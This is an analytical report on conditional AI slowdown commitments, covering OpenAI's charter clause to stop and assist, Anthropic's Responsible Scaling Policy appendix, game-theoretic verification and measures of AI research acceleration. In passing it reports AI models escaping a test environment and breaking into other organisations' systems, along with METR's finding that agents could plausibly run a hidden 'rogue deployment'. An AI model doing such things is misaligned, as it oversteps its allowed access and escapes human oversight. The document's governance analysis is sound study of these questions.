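# Conditional Slowdowns Among AI Developers and the Need to See Rivals' Progress

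## What a conditional slowdown has to observe

A conditional slowdown is an offer by one AI developer to slow or halt its work if other developers do the same or have reached some stated point. Such offers come from frontier developers, which train the most capable general AI models of their time and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made an early offer to stop competing with a safety-minded project, and assist it instead, if that project came close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, though other definitions differ. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has more recently made some promised delays depend on what its competitors have built and how well they protect it.

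Promises like these are conditional commitments, which bind only while a stated condition about other developers holds. Somebody therefore has to find out whether the condition holds, but companies have most of the relevant facts and good commercial reasons to keep them private.

### Why a developer may refuse to slow alone

Many people in the industry would accept a slower pace. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to support an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any single lab from slowing down alone. Some of that pressure comes from investors, who have staked enormous sums on continued progress, and some comes from American labs' and officials' fear of giving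 China the lead.

Another reason is safety, which could matter even to a developer with no interest in profit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, describes a world in which one developer pauses to add safeguards while the rest carry on. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay from June 2026, similarly says that one developer could pause alone immediately, but that this would mainly change who the front-runner is.

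This argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep building, and it leaves out a drawback. Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, grants in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company at the front also accelerates the field. Still, the argument explains why a developer might sincerely want a slowdown but be willing to slow down only if everyone else does. In the June essay, Anthropic said it expected to slow or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

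### The five parts of a conditional commitment

According to the same essay, a credible pause has to settle what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Two more questions need answers: how sure the adjudicator must be and what exactly the developer must then do. A conditional slowdown therefore has five parts: a trigger, an observer, a standard of proof, a required action and a way out.

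Suppose a developer promises, without naming an observer, to train no model larger than its present one as long as its main rival does the same. The developer would then presumably judge for itself whether the rival had held back, which the rival may not like. Companies disagree about who should judge. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) set Anthropic's June proposal beside a report in which OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules and accountability mechanisms.

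The required action is unclear because a developer can improve a model considerably without making it larger. The promise lapses when the rival resumes, but its terms don't specify whether a rumour of resumption is enough. If a developer demands proof before its promise binds but needs only a suspicion for it to lapse, the promise will seldom constrain it.

A conditional slowdown also needs a standard of proof, because better access may not settle whether a developer has crossed a line. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed Anthropic's own reports on how far AI is automating its research. In a May review, METR (2026) found that a staff survey Anthropic had cited offered little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. METR had extensive private data for the next report. In its *Review of the "Risks from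 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A willing company and a reviewer with extensive access can therefore differ over whether a line has been crossed, and two rivals relying on each other's press releases will differ more.

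### What there is to see

A commitment to slow down can depend on any of four things about a rival: its capabilities, its safeguards, its compliance with a promised slowdown, and its internal acceleration, meaning its use of its own AI systems to speed up its AI research. Evidence about one may be of little use in judging the others.

Capabilities are the easiest to see, at least for released models, which anyone can buy and test. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A rival's best model may also not be on sale. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), the public learns about a released system's capabilities at or near release, but outsiders have little insight into systems that a company runs only internally.

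Safeguards are harder to observe. Outsiders can attack a released model to see whether its refusals hold, but that reveals little about who inside the company can use an unrestricted version, or how closely anyone watches the AI agents that work there. METR has shown that outsiders can examine these safeguards if companies let them in. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents at AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge. Observers would also have to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

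Compliance can be assessed only after a developer has made a promise. A rival with dangerous models and poor safeguards may still be keeping a promise to train no new ones. In its June essay, Anthropic compared verifying compliance to arms control and judged it considerably harder, because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, their inputs have many ordinary uses, and whoever continues in secret could take the lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, therefore treats outside evaluators with employee-like access as the key step in verifying any promise to slow.

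### How AI speeds up AI research

Internal acceleration is the least visible of the four, and it determines how long any observation of the other three stays true. Two developers may have equally good models today while one improves its models twice as fast.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into thinking of ideas and choosing among them, designing experiments (largely writing code and preparing data), running the experiments on many machines, and analysing the results. An AI system can take over part of each activity. It writes code faster than a person and can monitor a training run overnight, and a company can run as many copies as its computing power allows. If the work produces a better model, the company uses that model in the next round of research, and the cycle repeats.

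Anthropic's June essay describes a test that the company repeats with each new model. The model is given code that trains a small AI system and asked to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The results were more mixed when Anthropic tested how well models choose what to try next. In 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful path, a Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggested next step to the researcher's 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

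People still supply much of the judgement, though AI's share is growing. In September 2026 Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

Speeding up one step of AI development does not speed up overall progress by the same amount, because the slower steps limit the pace. Anthropic has found that human review of code is now a bottleneck, and computing power may be another. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI, a figure the company thinks somewhat too high. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was observing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a much lower guess,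 that a roughly fivefold speed-up of labour would be enough. By that guess, a fourfold gain is most of the way to a doubling. Given this disagreement, a rival who obtained the poll would still not know how fast Anthropic was progressing.

Outsiders see little of this, partly because companies may never sell the models doing the work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that automating scarce expertise, including expertise in AI development, gives a company advantages too valuable to forgo. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected labs to keep research-capable models internal, and a fifth expected public release. Even if these models were released, public benchmarks would not show how much faster their developers now work, because benchmarks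 measure only what a model can do.

A more stubborn obstacle is that showing convincingly how research has sped up partly shows rivals how to do it. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave METR extensive access so that it could estimate the company's acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, relays METR's main result that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Chan and colleagues suggest sharing some measurements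 only with auditors or governments. This would keep the information from rivals, but they would have to take the auditor's word.

### How sure a developer has to be

Rivals will never see each other's progress perfectly, so it helps to know how much uncertainty a conditional slowdown can withstand. A small game in which two developers each choose to slow or to race gives a first answer. The invented numbers below show what one developer gets, and the other faces the same table.

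| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer slows** | 4 | 0 |
| **Developer races** | 3 | 2 |

This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to slow if the other slows and to race if the other races. Let p be the probability that the rival slows. Slowing is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Slowing is therefore at least as good when 4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3. A developer that thinks its rival has a 50% chance of slowing will race, although both would do better if both slowed.

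A monitor, such as an auditor, could inspect the rival and report "slowing" or "racing". Suppose the developer starts with a 1/2 probability that the rival is slowing, and the auditor correctly reports 90% of slowing rivals. Among 100 slowing and 100 racing rivals, the slowing ones produce 90 favourable reports. If f% of racing rivals pass as slowing, they produce another f. A favourable report is therefore right with probability 90/(90 + f), which reaches 2/3 only if f is 45 or less. If racing rivals fool the auditor 20% of the time, a favourable report means an 82% chance that the rival is slowing, which is enough. If they fool the auditor 60% of the time, the chance is only 60%, so the auditor is useless here, even if honest.

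A 45% failure rate sounds very forgiving, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is similarly hopeful about states racing to build superintelligence. It concludes that the trust needed is always short of certainty, and that verification could be far from perfect because an uncontrolled race would be so dangerous. The arithmetic supports this up to a point. If the value of slowing together rises from 4 to 10, our developer needs only a 2/9 probability that its rival will slow, so it would slow with no monitor at all. But the payoff from slowing alone matters just as much. If that payoff is −10 instead of 0 and the rest of the original table is unchanged, the developer needs a probability of about 92%, and the auditor may miss no more than 7.5% of cheats. Someone who thinks slowing alone would let an authoritarian state control the future will want a far better monitor than someone who thinks it would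 cost a year's revenue.

If the payoff for racing alone in the original table is 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and monitoring is no longer enough. Racing then yields 5 rather than 4 against a rival that slows, and 2 rather than 0 against a rival that races, so the developer would race even if it were certain that the rival was slowing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) arrives at a prisoner's dilemma by defining each side's security as its own capability minus a weighted share of its opponent's, which means that a side that pauses alone falls behind by definition. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the payoffs, arguing that racing raises the risks for the racer too and that the prize may be smaller than it looks.

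If the prisoner's dilemma is the right description, something has to make racing alone less attractive. A certain penalty of 2 restores the original table. An uncertain penalty must be larger. If inspectors catch only half of the cheats, the penalty must exceed 2 just to make cheating a losing bet. Repeated interaction can have a similar effect, and *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) notes that a repeated prisoner's dilemma may come to resemble a stag hunt. Suppose each developer slows down until the other cheats, then races in every later round. Cheating gains 1 today and loses 2 in each later round, so it does not pay if a developer values each round at least a third as much as the one before. If the cheating stays hidden for two rounds, that fraction rises to about 0.58. Developers therefore still need to see what their rivals are doing, because they cannot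 punish cheating they have not noticed. There also has to be a next round, which is doubtful if a secret lead in AI research could become permanent.

A conditional slowdown assumes that both developers would rather slow together than race together. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which this preference depends on the chance of disaster. Over a whole race, two safe players earn 59 each in expectation, while two unsafe players each earn 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping a disaster that wipes out their gains. The players therefore do better by both playing safe only if the chance of disaster exceeds about 13%. If one developer put that chance at 5% and its rival put it at 30%, they could fail to agree on a slowdown even if they knew everything about each other's laboratories.

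## OpenAI's promise to stop competing and assist

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing and assist if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do". It did not ask that project to slow down in return. OpenAI wrote that it was worried the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. A leading project with one fewer close competitor could take longer.

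OpenAI would therefore need to know how close its rival was to AGI and whether the rival deserved the help. Unlike the developers in the assurance game, it wouldn't need to check whether the rival was slowing down.

### What the clause leaves open

"Value-aligned" presumably means committed to principles like the charter's, which include spreading the benefits of AGI widely and not using it to harm humanity or concentrate power. Most AI companies would claim to fit that description. OpenAI could also find grounds to reject any rival, for example that a company has to make money for its shareholders or that a government might use AGI for its military.

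"Safety-conscious" can also be read strictly or loosely. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that scrutinises OpenAI's corporate restructuring, notes that Anthropic and Meta models have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. If one such incident disqualifies a project, neither Anthropic nor Meta is a candidate for OpenAI's assistance, but if a published safety policy is enough to qualify, hardly any candidates are ruled out.

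The charter gives an example of how close to AGI a project must be, saying that a typical trigger "might be" a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years. OpenAI did not say whose estimate of that chance would count. Its researchers might honestly give a rival a 40% chance while the rival's researchers honestly say 70%. Even if an estimate of 51% is well calibrated, projects given that estimate will miss the two-year date 49% of the time. OpenAI would then have given up its business for a project that was not finished on time, so its leaders have good reason to want more certainty than the example requires.

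The words "before we do" make the promise depend on how OpenAI's progress compares with its rival's. If two laboratories are level, neither is clearly going to build AGI first, so the condition may never hold in a close race, where the pressure to cut corners is probably worst. Another of the charter's principles is that OpenAI must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities to be effective. If OpenAI follows that principle, it will seldom be far enough behind for the promise to apply.

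OpenAI left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements", but the leading project has promised nothing. It has no duty to open its laboratory to OpenAI, accept OpenAI's help or slow down once OpenAI has stopped competing. The charter also does not specify who would decide whether the promise's conditions had been met, what evidence would be required, or whether OpenAI could resume competing if the other project stalled or dropped its safeguards. With several companies at the frontier, OpenAI's withdrawal might not reduce the pressure on the leader much.

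In 2018, nobody could have written good specifics for a race among companies that mostly didn't exist yet or weren't building such models. A loose promise kept in good faith may work better than a precise one based on wrong predictions. It has since become much clearer who is racing and what they are building, but in September 2026 Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to confirm the commitment and describe how it had prepared to carry it out.

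### From the charter to the 2026 principles

Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, was an early champion of the clause. According to Tech Brew, Amodei's notes show that preserving it was his top safety demand when Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker in April 2026 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed to the demand, but that Amodei then found that the deal let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger (quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*). "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. Altman does not remember the confrontation that followed, and Amodei now runs a competitor, so the account calls for some caution. If it is right, Microsoft gained a veto over mergers, one of the main ways OpenAI could assist a rival, little more than a year after OpenAI had promised to assist one.

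OpenAI restated the promise in a 2023 essay on how it planned to handle AGI. The essay mentions the charter clause about helping other organisations with safety instead of racing them late in AGI development, but leaves out the two-year example. It also defines AGI differently, as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". OpenAI added that it would probably be important for AGI projects to coordinate to slow down at critical junctures, and that major governments should have insight into very large training runs.

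In November of that year, OpenAI's board fired Altman and approached Amodei about replacing him and possibly merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Amodei declined both offers, according to two people briefed on the matter whom Reuters cites in *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023). A source told Palazzolo that the merger proposal was part of the effort to recruit Amodei as chief executive (*OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger*).

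Later testimony made the story less clear. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who sat on the board at the time, said under oath that Anthropic had initially expressed "excitement" about the merger, as Drew reported in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. Sutskever said the talks collapsed because of practical obstacles, and Marketing AI Institute suggests that these were likely both companies' complex agreements with investors. The institute also reports that Sutskever said former director Helen Toner had proposed the merger, and that Toner disputed his account.

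The board was not invoking the clause. It had a vacancy to fill, and its offer is not evidence that it thought Anthropic was close to AGI. But the episode suggests that a "case-by-case agreement" would be hard to reach quickly, even between boards with some interest in one.

The clause came up again in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by its non-profit. In a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agreed that the new company would publish the charter, "which describes the principles" it would use to carry out its mission. This is a weaker duty than keeping the charter's promises. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) treats the agreement as a renewed commitment to stop and assist, and quotes a lawyer in the Delaware Attorney General's office who called the charter a key concession.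 It also acknowledges that the clause does not legally bind the company, because OpenAI did not put it in the certificate of incorporation.

Then, in April 2026, OpenAI issued new principles without the clause. Leaving the promise out of this document did not withdraw it from the charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in June, as the California agreement requires. A heading in Desmarais (2026), *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, therefore goes further than the evidence when it says that OpenAI will no longer step aside. The new principles do suggest a different approach, however. In them, OpenAI expects that it may work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". That would be a joint halt, which fits OpenAI's later proposals for common thresholds better than leaving the field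 to a rival would.

### Who could judge a rival's progress

OpenAI's executives could make the decision quickly. They know their own models in detail, but they know a rival's models mainly through its products, its publications and what departing employees reveal. They would also be deciding whether to give up most of their company's value.

Under the California agreement, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security issues. They may therefore weigh the profits lost by stopping for a rival only if stopping counts as ordinary business strategy rather than a safety issue. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never publicly explained what "safety and security" covers.

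The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee already has the power to halt OpenAI's releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally requested a delay. As of September 2026, he was the only non-profit director who did not sit on the company's board. But the committee's remit is OpenAI's own models, its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has dedicated staff. So although it might be independent enough to order a stop, it would probably have to rely on management for information about the rival. If assistance took the form of a merger that changed who controlled OpenAI, the non-profit would also have to give the Attorney General at least 21 days' notice before consenting.

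The rival knows the most about its own progress, but it has a reason to exaggerate, because OpenAI could stop competing and start helping if it believes the rival is close to building AGI.

That leaves outsiders, such as an independent panel. A panel would have less at stake than either company, but it would need confidential evidence from both, because the clause depends on which of them is likely to build AGI first. If it saw only the rival's work, it could tell that the rival was close, but not whether OpenAI was closer.

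### The panel in the Microsoft agreement

OpenAI has agreed to outside judgement about AGI before, in its contract with Microsoft. From 2019, that contract allowed OpenAI to cut off Microsoft's access to its technology after AGI, and OpenAI's own board would decide when AGI had been reached, according to Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*. The charter's definition of AGI was too loose for such a valuable contract. A 2023 agreement reportedly counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

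Under another arrangement, which Microsoft (2025) announced in October 2025, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until that verification or through 2030, whichever came first.

The arrangement lasted six months. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which its payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. The announcement does not mention the panel. Willison infers that the AGI clause is no longer in effect. That seems right, because neither the payments nor Microsoft's licence, which runs through 2032, now appears to depend on a finding of AGI. The panel may still exist under an unpublished term, but it has no apparent role.

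Though short-lived, the panel offers some evidence that outside judging is plausible, since a frontier developer was willing to let outsiders rule on AGI with a great deal of money at stake. But the panel's task would have been much easier than judging the charter clause. It would have examined an existing system at the request of the company that built it and wanted a favourable verdict, whereas a judge of the charter clause would have to forecast the success of a company that might refuse to take part. And when Microsoft and OpenAI wanted certainty, they replaced the judgement about AGI with a date and a cap, which are easy to check.

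### Whether OpenAI should already have stopped

Farrow and Marantz suggest that the time for OpenAI to act may have come in June 2025, when Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started". On their reading of the charter, a takeoff was arguably reason enough for OpenAI to stop competing and help others.

The case has since become stronger. Google DeepMind said that AGI was close when it launched an institute to debate the consequences (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). Anthropic says that Claude leads about a quarter of its AI research and development. If AGI is more likely than not within two years, and a rival with a serious safety programme is at least as close to it as OpenAI, then OpenAI should already be negotiating terms. On this view, OpenAI chose even odds as its example so that it would act before the outcome was certain.

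OpenAI has some good replies. Altman was describing AI progress in general, and did not identify a rival that was ahead. The two-year trigger is only an example of what an agreement might contain. OpenAI could also argue that handing its researchers and computing power to a single competitor would concentrate power, which it is supposed to avoid under the charter.

These replies are mostly sound as readings of the text, but they would excuse OpenAI in almost any close race. If OpenAI may keep competing until a rival is unmistakably ahead, the clause binds it only once it has more or less lost, when its withdrawal would do little to relieve the pressure on the leader.

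### Applying the two-year trigger to Shane Legg's forecast

On 25 November 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. That deadline was about 13 months away, so the forecast seems to satisfy the charter's example of a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

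But Legg's forecast is about whether anyone will succeed, and the clause is about one project. There could be three contenders and a 65% chance that at least one succeeds in time. If they all depend on the same breakthrough and would succeed or fail together, each has a 65% chance and passes the test. If only one can succeed in time and they are equally matched, each has a chance of about 22% and none passes. Even if it were certain that one of these equally matched contenders would succeed, each would have only a 33% chance. If OpenAI is one of the three, only the other two could trigger the clause.

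Differing definitions of AGI cause a separate problem. Demis Hassabis, who also co-founded Google DeepMind and leads it, said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon'* that Hassabis means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, and has proposed an "Einstein Test" of whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) gives the expected dates as 2028 or even 2029. A two-year window from October 2026 ends in October 2028, roughly when Hassabis's range begins. Two founders of the same laboratory, presumably with access to much of the same evidence, therefore seem to have given forecasts that differ on whether the trigger is met.

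| Definition | What counts as AGI | What a judge would examine |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Performance across a large share of jobs |
| OpenAI's essay, 2023 | AI systems generally smarter than humans | Broad tests of intelligence |
| Microsoft agreement, 2023, as reported | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit | Financial projections |
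| Hassabis, 2026 | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Many cognitive tests, including original science |
| Legg's "Minimal AGI" | An artificial agent that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can | Tests of ordinary cognitive tasks |

A system could match a typical person at ordinary thinking and still be too unreliable, or too expensive, to outperform people at most paid work. The gap is wider still if the charter's definition covers physical work. Suppose, generously, that one named project accounts for the whole of Legg's 65%, and that a minimal AGI built before 2028 has a 60% chance of meeting the charter's definition by November 2028. The project's chance of success by this route is then 0.65 × 0.6, or 39%. For that chance to exceed 50%, the 60% would have to be at least 77%. Legg's estimate doesn't cover this second probability, and reasonable people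 could disagree widely about it.

OpenAI could not simply dismiss such forecasts as hype, though. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress and found that most forecasters, including AI experts, had expected too little. Company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. Scaling Legg's 13 months the same way gives a range of 13 to 39 months, with the two-year limit near the middle. This is a rough estimate because the pattern comes from shorter forecasts, but it shows that an ordinary forecasting error could easily determine whether OpenAI had to stop.

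To make a better estimate, OpenAI would need to know what Google DeepMind's unreleased models can do, how quickly they are improving and how much of the remaining work Google DeepMind knows how to do. Legg may have seen evidence on all of this, but the public has only a percentage estimate. The charter gives OpenAI no right to ask for more information.

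## Anthropic's promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic has promised to hold back if it is clearly ahead and cannot yet show that its models are safe, which is almost the reverse of OpenAI's promise to step aside if it fell behind a careful rival. Anthropic has also promised to match the safeguards of rivals that are level with it, if all of those rivals are well protected. Both of Anthropic's promises are in Appendix A of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and both depend on what it can find out about other companies.

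### How the promise to pause became conditional

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before a complete rewrite, still begins with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until safeguards keep the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic therefore had to wait for the safeguards regardless of what OpenAI or Google was doing. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause.

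Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. The company justifies the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem, in which a pause by one careful company may achieve little or even do harm. It therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit alone to the industry-wide measures.

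For AI that can automate AI research, Anthropic's own plans are much less demanding than the industry-wide recommendation. The plans include logging all its critical development work and using AI to search the logs for threats. The recommendation is that developers make a strong argument that nobody could use the models to cause a catastrophe, not even hackers backed by a leading state or a malicious insider as senior as the chief executive. A determined company could probably start the logging within months, but it might have to pause development for years before it could make the argument.

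Karnofsky (2026) explains Anthropic's decision in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its policy. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years their models would reach the point at which people understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time except by pausing, potentially for years, or by restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He thought slowing down like this would be a bad idea for Anthropic. The company therefore dropped its promise when it expected to have to keep it fairly soon, which is also when a company would be most likely to notice that a promise was unwise.

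Anthropic has amended the new policy four times. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still current in mid-November. The amendments changed the threshold that activates the main promises, but not what Anthropic promised to do about its competitors.

### What Appendix A requires

The first two of the appendix's three rows depend on a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

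| Scenario | Evidence required | Action owed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model or will imminently develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon | Require a strong argument that the company has contained catastrophic risk, and delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
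| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Match or exceed these competitors' overall protection, as far as Anthropic can judge it, and delay as needed until then |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

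Anthropic's promise to delay when it is in the lead is harder to trigger than to end. Anthropic must delay only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close, but it can resume as soon as it stops believing that its lead is significant. A rumour about a rival's new model might be enough to end the delay. The delay also lasts only until the model is safe or the lead is gone, whichever comes first. If Anthropic needed three years to make its safety argument and had a one-year lead, the promise would delay it by at most one year.

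The promise to match careful competitors has a different weakness, because it applies only if all close rivals have excellent safeguards. If four of five have them and the fifth has poor ones, Anthropic owes no delay under this promise. A rival can help create a duty for Anthropic by publishing convincing evidence of its own safeguards, and Anthropic writes that it hopes for such "legible demonstrations" from others. If two leading developers adopted the same promise, they could bind each other by publishing this evidence, or both could keep it private and owe nothing. As in the assurance game, either outcome could sustain itself.

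The condition for general upleveling is easier to meet because it requires evidence about only one competitor. Suppose OpenAI published a way of monitoring AI agents that caught twice as many dangerous actions as Anthropic's system for the same money. Anthropic would have to try to match that performance, even if it knew nothing about any other company. But general upleveling is a promise to improve safeguards, and keeping it does not necessarily slow AI development.

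Anthropic judges whether each scenario applies. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy. Outsiders can review and criticise Anthropic's published assessments of its own risks, but the policy gives no outsider the power to rule that a delay is due.

### Applying the appendix to three kinds of rival

Suppose that Anthropic has just trained a highly capable model and does not yet have a strong argument that it is safe.

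If inspectors with good access to every rival report that none will have a comparable model for two years, Anthropic is in the lead and must delay. If it needs one year to make the model safe, it waits a year and then resumes, perhaps still well ahead. If it needs three years, it may resume once it no longer believes its lead is significant, which could be well before the second year ends.

In another case, two rivals are about to finish comparable models, and Anthropic has strong evidence that both could contain the risks. Anthropic no longer has the kind of lead that would require a delay, but it must now match their safeguards. If both rivals can protect their models from state-backed thieves and Anthropic cannot, Anthropic must hold back until it can, though the rivals have no duty to wait for it.

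Now suppose that the two rivals publish little and admit no inspectors, and that Anthropic thinks each has a 70% chance of being far behind. If these chances are independent, the chance that both are far behind is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, which is too low to count as clear evidence. To be 90% sure about both, Anthropic would have to be about 95% sure about each, or about 97% if there were four rivals. Anthropic also lacks strong evidence that either rival has good safeguards. The appendix therefore does not require Anthropic to delay, because neither of the promises that require a delay applies and upleveling would not require one either.

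Anthropic might really be two years ahead, in which case it could wait with little harm to its competitive position. The promise would then fail in the situation Anthropic wrote it for, only because its rivals had not disclosed how far behind they were.

Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement, so it could decide to act as though it were ahead on weaker evidence than the table requires. The policy also says that the company may refrain from training or deploying models in other circumstances, and would strongly consider a pause to make them safer. Anthropic added this statement in April, after version 3.0, and its version history describes the change as clarifying a freedom it already had (Anthropic, 2026). Every developer is free to pause with or without a policy, so a rival trying to predict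 Anthropic's behaviour would learn more from the company's record than from this statement.

Better information would not always lead Anthropic to delay. If it learned that a close rival had weak safeguards, it would know that it was not far ahead and that not all its competitors were careful. Its promises would then require no more of it than if it had learned nothing.

### The threshold for automated research

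Under Version 3.4, a developer crosses the threshold for highly capable models if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. It also crosses the threshold if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress that is probably related to AI doing the research.

The acceleration counts only if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which aggregate AI capabilities improve. It compares the new rate with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without that help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

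"Twice the rate" means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, computing power triples and improved algorithms make each unit of computing 3 times as effective, so effective computing power grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Over two such years, it grows by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. A developer progressing at twice the normal rate would therefore achieve about an 81-fold gain in one year, not the 18-fold gain that doubling 9 would give.

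Doubling the pace of progress is more demanding than it may sound, because automated research improves algorithms more directly than it produces chips. If computing power still only triples in the year, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. This helps explain why Anthropic distinguishes doubling the pace of progress from doubling its researchers' productivity.

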